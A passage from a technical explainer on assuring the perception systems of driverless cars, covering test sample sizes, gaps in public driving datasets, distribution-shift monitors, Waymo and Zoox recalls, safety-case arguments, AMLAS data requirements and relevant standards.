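Five kinds of weather, five distances and two kinds of lighting already make 50 conditions. A classifier with 20 classes then has 1,000 combinations of class and condition, and at 3,000 images each the developer needs 3 million independent images.

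Testing 3,000 images from all the combinations together would take far less work, but would only bound the average failure rate. Each combination would get about three images, and three successes show only that its failure rate is below 63 per cent. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because the $3/n$ approximation doesn't work for such small numbers.) Even 3 million images may be too few, because the 95 per cent confidence applies to each combination separately. If all 1,000 combinations had a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, about 50 would still pass by luck. To be 95 per cent confident in all the bounds at once, a tester would need about 9,900 images per combination, or 9.9 million in total.

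Current detectors are far from passing such a test on single images. The detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested missed 22 per cent of pedestrians on average, so they would probably fail within the first few images. But a car's camera captures each pedestrian many times as the car approaches, so a developer can count encounters instead of images and define a failure as recognising the pedestrian too late to stop.

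Counting encounters also avoids treating successive video frames as independent tests. If a camera takes ten frames a second and a pedestrian is in view for six seconds, it records 60 images of the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. A classifier that recognises her in one frame will probably recognise her in the next. With $m$ frames per encounter and a correlation $\rho$ between their results, $n$ frames are worth about

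$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.9, then 3,000 frames from 50 encounters are worth only about 55, and a clean result shows a failure rate below 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. Different encounters can also be correlated if they share a street, a camera or a rainy afternoon. The test loses its meaning, too, if engineers retrain the classifier after each failure and test it again on the same images.

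Each class needs 150,000 independent images, so dividing classes more narrowly makes the test larger. Splitting "person" into "child", "adult" and "wheelchair user" raises the number of classes from 20 to 22 and adds 300,000 images. The 80 visual names in Mori's tree would need 12 million. An extra attribute can add even more, because distinguishing wet roads from dry ones doubles the number of conditions and therefore the total number of images. Rare classes are the hardest to supply with enough images. The nuScenes dataset, for example, has only 638 boxes around police vehicles.

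Merging labels doesn't remove this cost, because the developer still needs enough test images of each group in each condition to find a hidden subclass. Merging saves money only where the groups are about equally easy to recognise, which the developer has to check first.

Relaxing the error bound for less dangerous combinations is a better way to reduce the number of images needed. If an error rate of 1 in 100 is acceptable for 900 of the 1,000 combinations, because confusing a taxi with a truck does little harm, those 900 need only 300 images each. The other 100 still need 3,000 each, so the total falls from 3 million to 570,000. As with overweighting in training, someone has to judge correctly which cases are dangerous.

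### How far the public datasets reach

Published driving datasets fall far short of a specification like this, particularly at long distances. In *Domain-centric ADAS datasets*, Diviš, Schuster and Hrúz (2023) counted the annotated objects in six datasets that were farther away than a car's stopping distance from 130 km/h, the recommended speed on German motorways. They used only the forward cameras and assumed a steady deceleration of 7 m/s² on a dry road, which gives a stopping distance of 92.58 metres from that speed, compared with about 55 metres from 100 km/h and under 14 metres from 50 km/h.

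| Dataset | Roads | Pedestrians beyond 92.58 m | Vehicles beyond 92.58 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Urban | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo | Urban | 0 | 0 |
| Lyft Level 5 | Urban | 55 | 1,574 |
| nuScenes | Urban | 6 | 2,464 |
| A2D2 (Audi) | Urban, country, motorway | 0 | 4 |
| ONCE | Urban, country, motorway | 0 | 0 |

The shortage of distant vehicles matters less for the four urban datasets, since a car at 50 km/h needs only 14 metres to stop. It is more worrying for A2D2 and ONCE, which include motorways but together have only four vehicles at the distance that motorway speeds require. The distance actually needed is even longer, because the calculation assumes that the car brakes the instant the object comes into range, and a one-second delay at motorway speed adds 36 metres.

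Diviš and colleagues blame the shortage of labelled distant pedestrians on low camera resolution, the recording conditions and annotation rules that leave out very small objects. Distant pedestrians without boxes then count as background in training, like the unmarked rubbish bins in the earlier example. The small numbers also limit testing. A detector that found all six distant pedestrians in nuScenes would have shown only that it misses fewer than 39 per cent of distant pedestrians in general.

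Similar frames make the datasets look larger than they are. The audit measured how much the picture changes from one frame to the next, and found stretches where the recording car was waiting at junctions or in traffic jams. It gives two figures for the share of such frames in nuScenes, 2.3 and 9.55 per cent, and the lower one fits its count of 786 static images better. Frames recorded while the car was moving are also related. nuScenes has more than a million boxes, but they come from 1,000 scenes. Weather and lighting hardly change within a scene, so the dataset has about 1,000 independent observations of them, or one for each combination in the example above.

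These datasets date from 2012 to 2021, and researchers built them for general use. Carmakers' private collections are larger and may cover a much wider range of conditions, but outsiders cannot audit them.

### Monitors that compare the road with the training data

A specification can also go out of date, as new vehicles appear and a service expands to other cities. Developers can watch for this with a run-time monitor, a program that compares what the car's sensors record with the training data. One family of monitors, called SafeML, makes the comparison with cumulative distributions. For a measurement such as the brightness of one pixel, $F(v)$ is the share of images in which it is at most $v$. The simplest of SafeML's distances is the largest gap between the training and field distributions:

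$$D = \max_v \big|F_{\text{train}}(v) - F_{\text{field}}(v)\big|$$

If a given pixel is darker than some value in 30 per cent of the training images and 70 per cent of the images the car records at dusk, $D$ is at least 0.4.

*Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for a traffic-sign classifier. The monitor collects a batch of images that the classifier has given the same label and uses distance measures to compare them with the training images of that class, discarding differences that could be due to chance. If the batch is close enough to the training images, the car accepts the label. If it falls slightly short, the monitor collects more images, and if it falls far short, the car prompts a human to take over. Experts have to set the thresholds for each distance measure, and there is no published standard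 for them.

Each batch in Aslansefat and colleagues' test had 15 images. If a car records ten frames a second, it needs 1.5 seconds to collect 15 successive frames of one sign, and at the speed of the Tempe car it travels 30 metres in that time. But these frames are nearly identical, so together they contain little more information than a single image. The car might have to drive many kilometres to pass 15 different signs of the same kind. The researchers accept that a driver may not have time to respond, and suggest remote control for cars without a steering wheel.

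Batching also makes single strange objects hard to detect. If the classifier labels one deer "pedestrian" and the other 14 images in the batch show pedestrians, the deer can change $F_{\text{field}}$ by at most 1/15, or about 0.07. The method is therefore better suited to detecting gradual or widespread changes, such as fog or a dirty lens, than an object in the road from an unlisted class.

In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist tested the SafeML monitor on nuImages, a collection of 93,000 annotated driving images with 23 classes. They cut out the annotated objects and trained a network to classify them. Its accuracy on the test images averaged 91 per cent across the classes. Where a class had lower accuracy, its test images tended to be statistically farther from its training images. Road barriers had the lowest accuracy (76 per cent)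 and an unusually large distance. The researchers attribute this to the variety of objects that count as barriers, and suggest splitting the class. These distances might therefore help developers find labels that are too broad.

This is weak evidence that the monitor can detect changes on the road. The researchers made their test set by randomly splitting nuImages' validation images, so it contained no new city, season or camera. The distances show which classes vary most or are hardest to learn, but this test did not establish that they would grow in time to warn a driver. The program was also too slow to run in a moving car, and the researchers had not yet set any thresholds.

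Other monitors judge each image separately. Sahu and Carlan used one that detects unfamiliar patterns of activity inside the network. Artificial snow raised the share of stop signs their classifier missed from 3.33 to 32.6 per cent. Among the images the monitor accepted, the share was 7.9 per cent. The monitor's usefulness also depends on how many images it rejects, because if it rejects the camera's images whenever it snows, the car is in effect outside its operating domain in snow.

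### What the robotaxi recalls reveal

Robotaxi companies have recently reported several failures in conditions that a data specification could have listed. In some cases the car didn't recognise the condition, and in others it recognised the condition but responded wrongly. More training images would mainly help with failures of recognition. Each vehicle recall covers all the vehicles running the software, not only those that failed.

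| Condition | Company, vehicles | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus with red lights flashing | Waymo, 3,067 | Car slowed or stopped for the bus | Drove on too early |
| Flooded road | Waymo, 3,791 | Car detected the water | Slowed but did not stop |
| Motorway construction zone | Waymo, 3,871 | Failed in some cases | Gave other hazards priority in some cases |
| Heavy smoke | Zoox, 105 | Failed | Drove in, then braked hard |

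The flooding case is the clearest failure to respond. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". More training images of floods could have changed this only if the car was unsure how deep the water was, and the word "potentially" suggests that it may have been. In that case, the expected-cost rule would favour stopping if driving into deep water is much worse than a needless wait.

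Waymo first responded by changing the operating domain. On the same day, it used weather controls and map changes to keep cars off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This reduces the number of conditions the company has to show it can handle, but it works only if Waymo can predict which roads will flood. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis* reported in May that service in San Antonio, where the incident happened, was still suspended.

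The school-bus recall of December 2025 also concerned cars that had apparently recognised the hazard. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped or began to stop for a bus, then moved off before its lights had gone out or its stop arm had folded back. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that it had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses, and that the software could treat a waiting car as being in the bus's way. The school-bus label therefore triggered the rule that made the car drive on.

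The repair may have been incomplete. Carscoops reported that the recall covered software released before 5 November 2025. Texas officials had counted 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that the Austin school district recorded another on 1 December. But Waymo said its recent fixes were sufficient and refused to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

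NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's construction-zone recall, lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars did not recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed motorway lanes. Waymo attributes the May incidents to failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It restricted motorway driving, updated the software from 16 June and began resuming motorway trips on 25 June. The update improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority and makes the car slow down when it may be in one. Waymo did not report how much each change contributed.

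Test results from a fleet may not be independent. The seven cars all ran the same driving system, so a weakness in one was probably shared by all, whereas seven human drivers would have differed in eyesight and judgement.

Of the four recalls, Zoox's best fits a gap in the data specification. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox car in Las Vegas drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* reports that the scene had no cones around it yet and that a remote employee had to tell the car to reverse. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox writes that its software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations.

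News reports differ on what the repair changed. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) describes it as improving an existing ability to detect heavy smoke. Quartz (2026) quotes a longer version of the company's statement, in which the software could already detect active emergency scenes and the update added heavy smoke "in certain situations". If the longer version is right, smoke was probably missing from the conditions the software was designed to recognise. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the training data also lacked images of it.

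### Rare exceptions or foreseeable conditions

Zoox said the smoke incident was the only one of its kind it had had. A company in this position can fairly argue that it can't test every combination of conditions, and that any hazard looks obvious after an incident. The calculation above supports the first point, since covering even 1,000 combinations requires millions of images.

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of cars driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, or failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Such scenes, Morrison writes, "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'", and being unable to detect and handle them is a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a system that works as built but was not designed or trained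 well enough for its task. As CNA's *Companies must address self-driving car interference with emergency vehicles, US says* notes, NHTSA didn't name any companies or specific incidents, so outsiders can't check how often the pattern occurred.

Part of the disagreement is about what "rare" means. Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week. A condition that occurs once in a million trips would be rare for any one passenger, but Waymo's fleet would meet it about 26 times a year. Zoox, with 105 cars, would meet it far less often and could truthfully report a single case. For a data specification, though, rarity matters less than whether a designer could have listed the condition beforehand. A designer could easily list fires, floods, roadworks and school buses, and highway authorities often publish the dates and places of planned roadworks. Specific combinations are harder to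 foresee, such as smoke thick enough to hide a fire engine before anyone has put out cones.

Developers can reduce the number of conditions they have to foresee by listing effects instead of causes. For example, "camera visibility below 30 metres" covers fog, smoke, dust and spray, as well as causes nobody thought of. A car that slows down whenever visibility is shorter than its stopping distance doesn't have to identify the cause. But this works only for the car's own visibility, and the car must still recognise a firefighter directing traffic as a firefighter.

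NHTSA plans to turn some of these expectations into tests. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars and finalise the requirements before President Trump's term ends. Morrison told Stillman that manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. Fixed tests could provide that certainty, but they would give much less certainty about safety. If a car handled 20 out of 20 staged emergency scenes, the same formula as before would show only that it fails in fewer than 14 per cent of such scenes. This would hold only if the scenes were a fair sample of real ones and the manufacturer hadn't tuned the software to the test.

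## Justifying the choices in a safety case

Testing can't cover every condition, so somebody at the company has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to let a car drive on public roads. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision, so that people who weren't involved can check them. Industries such as nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control already require safety cases, as Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*.

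### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a claim about the whole system, such as "the car stops for pedestrians who cross in front of it". The developer keeps dividing this into narrower claims until each can be supported with evidence such as a test result. An argument explains why the narrower claims together are enough to support the broader one. The developer also writes down the assumptions. If the case assumes that the car drives only in daylight, its claims don't apply at night. Many engineers draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a separate symbol for each part.

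Evidence can be accurate and still fail to support the claim it is meant to support. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) suggests checking that a method measures what the claim requires, that it is known to work and that the engineers applied it correctly. For example, high agreement between annotators is good evidence that they label consistently, but it does little to show that the labels are correct, since the annotators may all have followed the same bad instruction.

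### From crashes to missed frames

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found a gap in earlier safety cases for automated driving. One includes the sample claims that the vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles and that its detector identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. Nothing connects the two claims, so a reader can't tell whether 87 per cent is enough.

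Their method starts with a limit on how often errors in perception may cause a crash, and treats that limit as a budget. The developer divides the budget among the hazards in the vehicle's hazard analysis and keeps a share for hazards nobody listed. The share $\gamma_i$ for hazard $i$ must cover the product of three probabilities:

$$\gamma_i \ge P(\text{situation}_i)\times P(\text{error}_i \mid \text{situation}_i)\times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{situation}_i, \text{error}_i)$$

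The "situation" is one where the wrong behaviour would lead to a crash, for example when a pedestrian is crossing ahead. The "error" is a run of mistakes long enough to cause that behaviour.

As an invented example, suppose the budget allows one crash with a crossing pedestrian per 100 million kilometres. The car meets such a pedestrian every 10 kilometres, and one error in ten ends in a crash; in the other nine, the pedestrian has time to step back. The error rate can then be at most $10^{-8}/(0.1 \times 0.1)$, or one in a million encounters. Salay and colleagues next split this rate by conditions that affect what the car sees, such as darkness. If a fifth of the encounters happen at night and the daytime rate is 0.2 in a million, the night rate can be as high as 4.2 in a million.

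The last step converts the target failure rate per encounter into a rate per image, and the result depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose the car fails only if it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames from the last second in which it could still stop. If the misses are independent, a detector that misses her in 25 per cent of frames meets the target, because $0.25^{10}$ is just under one in a million. If a miss in one frame means a miss in all ten, the rate for a single frame must be one in a million. In examples from Salay and colleagues, rain may disturb each measurement of an oncoming car separately, but a reflective surface on that car will disturb all of them.

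Their allowance for small test sets needs correcting before anyone uses it for rare errors. It adds a margin to the measured error rate $m$ from $N$ images:

$$m + z\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}},$$

where $z$ is 2.58 for 99 per cent confidence. If the detector makes no errors, $m$ is zero and so is the margin, even with only 31 images. The rule of three would put the limit at about 10 per cent. (The printed definition of $m$ also counts the frames without the error, although the rest of the paper uses $m$ as an error rate.)

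The reserve for unlisted hazards is also hard to set. Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of crash types that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves 0.6 per cent for the reserve. They acknowledge that this assumes driverless cars crash in the same ways as human drivers. Few people would drive into heavy smoke as the Zoox car did, so the list could miss much more than 0.6 per cent of driverless-car crashes.

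### What AMLAS asks of the data

A developer can't work out from an error budget alone which images to collect. The University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a trained component. The method has six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which presents a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, reports that AMLAS produces 34 items of evidence.

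In the data stage, developers write requirements for four properties, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) explains with examples:

- **Relevance** is how closely the data match the intended use. A system for British hospitals should learn from X-ray machines that those hospitals have.
- **Completeness** is how well the data cover the measurable conditions of use, such as sunlight, cloud and street lighting.
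- **Accuracy** includes the labels. If the car must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, the annotators need a rule for which part of the body marks the position.
- **Balance** is how the examples are distributed. In the data for one model that predicts kidney failure, 93.6 per cent of the patients were men, although doctors would use it for both sexes.

Balance can be judged from the dataset alone, but completeness depends on the conditions in which the system will operate. A dataset with equal numbers of children and adults is balanced by age, but it is incomplete if the car will drive in fog and none of the images show fog. Developers must also justify the requirements in writing, log how they produced the data, and keep a verification set separate from the development data.

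Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, applied the same four properties shortly before York published the full guidance. They began with the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian using a crossing, and derived requirements for the detector from it. At 50 metres it must identify anyone on or near the crossing, place them within 50 centimetres of their true position, and miss them in no more than one frame in five. They then wrote requirements for the data and checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, against them.

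| Property | Requirement | What they found in JAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Crossings and pedestrians of the kinds found in Britain | No British recordings, people with disabilities or umbrellas |
| Completeness | A sufficient range of weather, light, people, distances, occlusion and sensor faults | No fog, sunsets or running pedestrians, and few people as far away as 50 m |
| Accuracy | Every pedestrian labelled, in a box at most 10 per cent too large | No information on how anyone checked the boxes |
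| Balance | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | No control over the numbers |

A developer could find most of these gaps before training anything. A detector trained on JAAD missed 29 per cent of pedestrians, on a standard average over several false-alarm settings, and 47 per cent of the smallest unobstructed ones. This is not a direct test of the one-in-five rule, because the detector was tested without a system for tracking pedestrians from frame to frame.

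Some of the requirements are open to question. Gauerhof and colleagues derive the 50 metres from a car at 60 km/h that loses 20 km/h of speed each second, but such a car stops in 25 metres. It would need 50 metres if it braked half as hard, or if it braked just as hard after a delay of 1.5 seconds. They also accept JAAD's cameras as similar enough to the car's, but say elsewhere that JAAD's were consumer models not normally used on automated vehicles.

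The example's most important assumption is that pedestrians cross only at the crossing. This assumption is explicit and keeps the example simple, and a safety case is meant to expose assumptions like it. A reviewer who knew the road in Tempe would have rejected it.

### A worked argument for pedestrians

Suppose a company wants to claim that its car recognises pedestrians well enough in its ODD, which is city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or under street lamps, without snow. "Well enough" means the rate in the example above, at most one encounter in a million in which the car misses a pedestrian until it can no longer stop. The company could divide the claim like this:

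| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The label set covers everyone the car may meet | Classes traced to traffic duties and possible harm, checked against accident records |
| The class definitions settle borderline cases | A rulebook, and a trial in which new annotators apply it to difficult images |
| Annotators follow the definitions consistently | Agreement between annotators working separately, with results for each group |
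| The training mix suits the task | Image counts, comparisons with other mixes, and miss rates for each group and condition |
| The car responds safely to what the labels leave out | Tests with objects held back from training, and tests of the obstacle channel |
| The other five claims stay true after release | Field monitoring, and written rules for retesting |

The label set is open to doubt because the laws and accident records used to justify it describe the past. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw when many datasets were made, so a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If a planner then assumes walking pace for a rider travelling at 25 km/h, its predicted position for the rider will be wrong by about 11 metres after two seconds.

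Class definitions settle only the cases their writers thought of. *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (Gauerhof, 2024) reprints a 2018 safety case that includes a separate claim that the pedestrian classes are described accurately. If the specification leaves out firefighters, the training data may leave them out too, and the network may then fail to recognise one. A trial on random images is unlikely to expose such an omission. If a case occurs once in 10,000 images, a trial with 1,000 images has about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

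Consistency is easier to measure, but an average can hide the cases that matter. If 1 per cent of the people in the images are hard to classify and annotators disagree about every one of them, overall agreement can still be 99 per cent. The procedure for settling disagreements also matters. The AMLAS guidance cites a study in which a model for reading eye scans made 30 per cent fewer errors when its labels came from three specialists who resolved their disagreements instead of taking a majority vote.

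To justify its training mix, the company can count its images by condition. The safety argument in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) treats this coverage separately from label correctness, since either can be good while the other is bad. The paper's software also suggests what to record next. In its example, six motorway photographs cover 32 of 57 pairs of conditions, and the suggested seventh photograph would cover seven more. But these counts don't show whether a mix that helps one group harms another.

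The evidence on unlisted objects is probably the weakest of the six, because engineers can hold back from training only objects they have thought of, and published detectors still miss many unfamiliar objects or raise too many false alarms. The claim about later changes depends on the company noticing the classifier's failures. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps out of its way, there may be no hard braking or collision to alert anyone.

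### Why the choice of images needs its own justification

In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a safety requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it. A neural network has no such lines, and its training images determine much of the behaviour that written instructions would otherwise specify. Abrecht and colleagues therefore treat selecting training data as a design decision, like choosing the loss function and architecture. They want developers to explain why each decision was sensible or necessary and to look for harm it may have caused.

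Good test results are not enough to justify the choice of class labels and training images in a safety case, because tests don't reveal every side effect of those choices. For example, two networks can have the same test score but fail on different people.

Suppose a company trains its network on ten times as many images of wheelchair users as before. The network's miss rate for wheelchair users falls from 30 to 15 per cent, but its miss rate for people with canes rises from 20 to 24 per cent. If the car encounters five times as many people with canes as wheelchair users, then for every 100 wheelchair users, the change prevents 15 misses but causes 20 among the 500 people with canes. The company might still prefer the new mix because it narrows the gap between the groups, or it might look for a third mix that helps both. Whichever mix it chooses, the safety case should include the comparison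 and the reason for the choice.

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) proposes two steps for justifying a dataset. First, developers specify what it should contain, including easily forgotten details such as sensor ageing and small differences in how each car's camera is mounted, and check that the images match. Second, they analyse the raw images for gaps that no written description would mention. For example, they can train a network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, then look for regions of the resulting space that contain few images.

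The split between training and test images also needs justifying. If frames from one video are in both sets, the classifier is tested on nearly the same images of people that it was trained on. Cityscapes, a public dataset of street scenes, avoids this by assigning each city to only one set.

### Demanding more evidence for the worst confusions

A company can't examine every possible confusion equally closely. The dataset with 313 kinds of traffic sign has 97,656 ways to mistake one kind for another, counting each direction separately. *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification* (Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg, 2021) proposes a way to rank these confusions by risk. Developers measure how similar the classes are, rate how vulnerable the classifier is to each confusion, and combine this with how severe the consequences would be. They then require more convincing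 evidence against the riskiest confusions.

The table illustrates the idea with invented ratings from 1 to 5, multiplied together.

| Sign | Classifier's answer | Vulnerability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h limit | 80 km/h limit | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| 80 km/h limit | 30 km/h limit | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Stop | Give way | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Speed limit signs for 30 and 80 look alike, but reading 30 as 80 is far more dangerous than reading 80 as 30. To guard against the more dangerous error, a company might require 3,000 test images instead of 300, and that the classifier's reading be compared with the speed limit on the car's map.

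Measuring similarity between signs is useful because a dangerous confusion may be too rare to show up in a confusion matrix. A network can represent signs similarly even when they look different to people, especially at a distance or in poor light, so developers should measure similarity in the network's features as well as in the pictures. The ranking also needs to account for how often the car encounters each sign, and it can't include signs that are missing from the label set.

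For pedestrians, the method would require little evidence that the classifier can tell adults from elderly people, if the car treats both the same way, but much more evidence that it doesn't mistake a person for a post. Abrecht and colleagues similarly consider it more dangerous to label a person as road than to label a bus as a truck.

### What standards and law require

The main technical standards for automated driving are voluntary, though a customer can make them binding by contract. None of them lists classes that every car must recognise.

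| Text | Date | Legal force | Main demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | June 2022 | Voluntary | Find conditions that trigger failures, and limit the remaining risk |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Voluntary | Manage AI safety, including datasets, throughout the product's life |
| UL 4600 | April 2020, third edition March 2023 | Voluntary | Write a safety case that covers perception and machine learning |
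| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | August 2022, consolidated March 2026 | Binding for type-approval | Detect and respond to relevant objects and events in the ODD |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Binding, but mostly indirect for vehicles | Take its high-risk requirements into account in future vehicle rules |

ISO 21448 covers harm caused by systems that have no broken parts, as when a classifier fails to recognise someone. An incomplete label set falls within its scope. According to Abrecht and colleagues, clause 11 requires developers to validate that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13 requires them to monitor the system in the field. But Gauerhof points out that the standard does not explicitly cover how to assure the safety of machine learning.

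ISO/PAS 8800 was written to fill that gap for road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before experts have agreed on a full standard. It covers datasets from requirements to maintenance, but leaves the developer to decide which classes and how many images are enough. UL 4600, an American standard, also relies on the developer's argument and sets no pass mark for a classifier.

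Regulation 2022/1426 has more force, because it sets the rules under which authorities in the European Union approve the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The authorities assess what the vehicle does and how the manufacturer manages safety. A manufacturer could in principle satisfy them with a classifier that has four classes or 125, provided the car responds properly to whatever it meets in its ODD.

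Article 10 of the AI Act requires the data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. These requirements closely resemble the four properties in AMLAS. But Article 2 exempts products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws from most of the Act's direct duties, including this one. Instead, the Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A carmaker that cites Article 10 in its safety case is therefore following good practice rather than meeting a direct obligation.

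### When the test labels share the classifier's mistakes

Suppose a company's rulebook tells annotators to label people on mobility scooters as "vehicle", and they do so in both the training and the test images. A classifier that learns this rule perfectly will score 100 per cent on the test, even if a car using it then treats those people as small cars. Adding more test images won't reveal the problem if they are labelled using the same rulebook.

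An independent review can reveal the problem if the reviewers don't see the original labels or use the original list. They could describe each person in their own words and say how a driver should respond, and the company could then compare their answers with its labels. The company should deliberately include many unusual images, because a random sample would contain few mobility scooters.

The company can also estimate how many people are missing from its labels altogether. Suppose one team marks 950 pedestrians in a set of images, another marks 940, and 900 are the same people. Together they have found 990. If the teams work independently, the total is about

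$$\frac{950 \times 940}{900} \approx 992,$$

so both have missed about two. But if 50 more people are so deep in shadow that neither team can see them, the estimate doesn't change. Lidar recordings or staged scenes, in which the company knows where everyone is, give a better check on such cases.

A car with an obstacle channel that doesn't learn from the same labels as the classifier can save a recording whenever the two disagree. These recordings give engineers examples that their test set lacks, though not of hazards that both systems miss.

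### Who decides that the data are complete

The requirements for the crossing example repeatedly call for a "sufficient range", but the researchers don't say how many images that would take. Under AMLAS, developers should measure completeness against stated conditions, so a reviewer can check it. But a dataset can cover every stated condition and still lack one that nobody stated, like the smoke in some of the cases behind the 2026 recalls. The company could reduce this risk by having people outside the development team, such as firefighters, disability organisations and crash investigators, add to the list of conditions before it sees any test results.

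Field monitoring can add conditions later. For a safety case that relies on this to be convincing, the company should state in advance what it will count as a warning, who will examine it, and when it will restrict the car's operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself). If it promises only to "monitor performance", it can explain away each incident as an exception. It also needs to sample ordinary driving in which nothing seemed to go wrong, since the car can miss a pedestrian without triggering a warning.

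### Changing the label set after release

Suppose the company finds that its car handles scooter riders badly and adds a class for them. This may well make the car safer, but it can also invalidate evidence about the older classes. In the example at the start, "vehicle" had a score of 2.0 and a probability of 63 per cent. If the new class gets a score of 1.5 and the other scores stay the same, the probability of "vehicle" falls to 46 per cent. Software that discards anything below 50 per cent would now ignore the vehicle.

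In practice, adding a class for scooter riders also changes the scores for the existing classes, because the company has to retrain the network. The old test images need new labels too. If scooter riders are still labelled as pedestrians, the test will count the new classifier's correct answers as errors. Each existing class can now be mistaken for the new one, and the new one for it, which adds 46 possible confusions to a set of 23 classes. The planner also needs a rule for how to treat scooter riders.

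Salay and colleagues designed their argument so that most of it still applies after retraining. The hazards and how often the car meets them usually stay the same, so engineers need to recheck only the per-frame error rates. However, they define the perception task by its inputs and possible outputs, so adding a class changes the task, and the company has to review the structure of the argument as well as its numbers.

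The company could agree on retesting rules before release, for example:

| Change | What the company must redo |
|---|---|
| More training images, same labels | All recognition tests, compared group by group with the old version |
| New definition of a class | The same tests, after relabelling images near the old boundary |
| New class | The same tests, after relabelling, plus the ranking of confusions and the planner's rules |
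| New city | The reviews of the label set and coverage, the exposure figures, and tests on local images |

If a new version of the classifier detects 50 pedestrians that the old one missed but misses 10 that the old one detected, the engineers should look at those 10 before release. They also need some fresh test images for each new version.

These rules make frequent updates expensive, so a company may be tempted to leave a known gap in its label set rather than repeat so many tests. It can reduce the risk from the gap by restricting the ODD or relying more on the obstacle channel while it prepares the new version.

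### What remains unproven

The published examples show that a structured argument can expose missing data and weak assumptions. They do not establish that cars developed with a formal safety case crash less often than cars developed with the same effort but without one. A fair comparison would be difficult, because a company that writes a careful safety case probably differs from its rivals in other ways.

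There is also no agreement on how much evidence is enough. According to the 2018 safety case that Gauerhof reprints, the industry had not settled on which methods to use, how much weight to give each kind of evidence, or when to stop testing. The later standards give developers more guidance on what to consider, but two competent reviewers could still read the same worked argument and disagree about whether the car should be allowed to drive.
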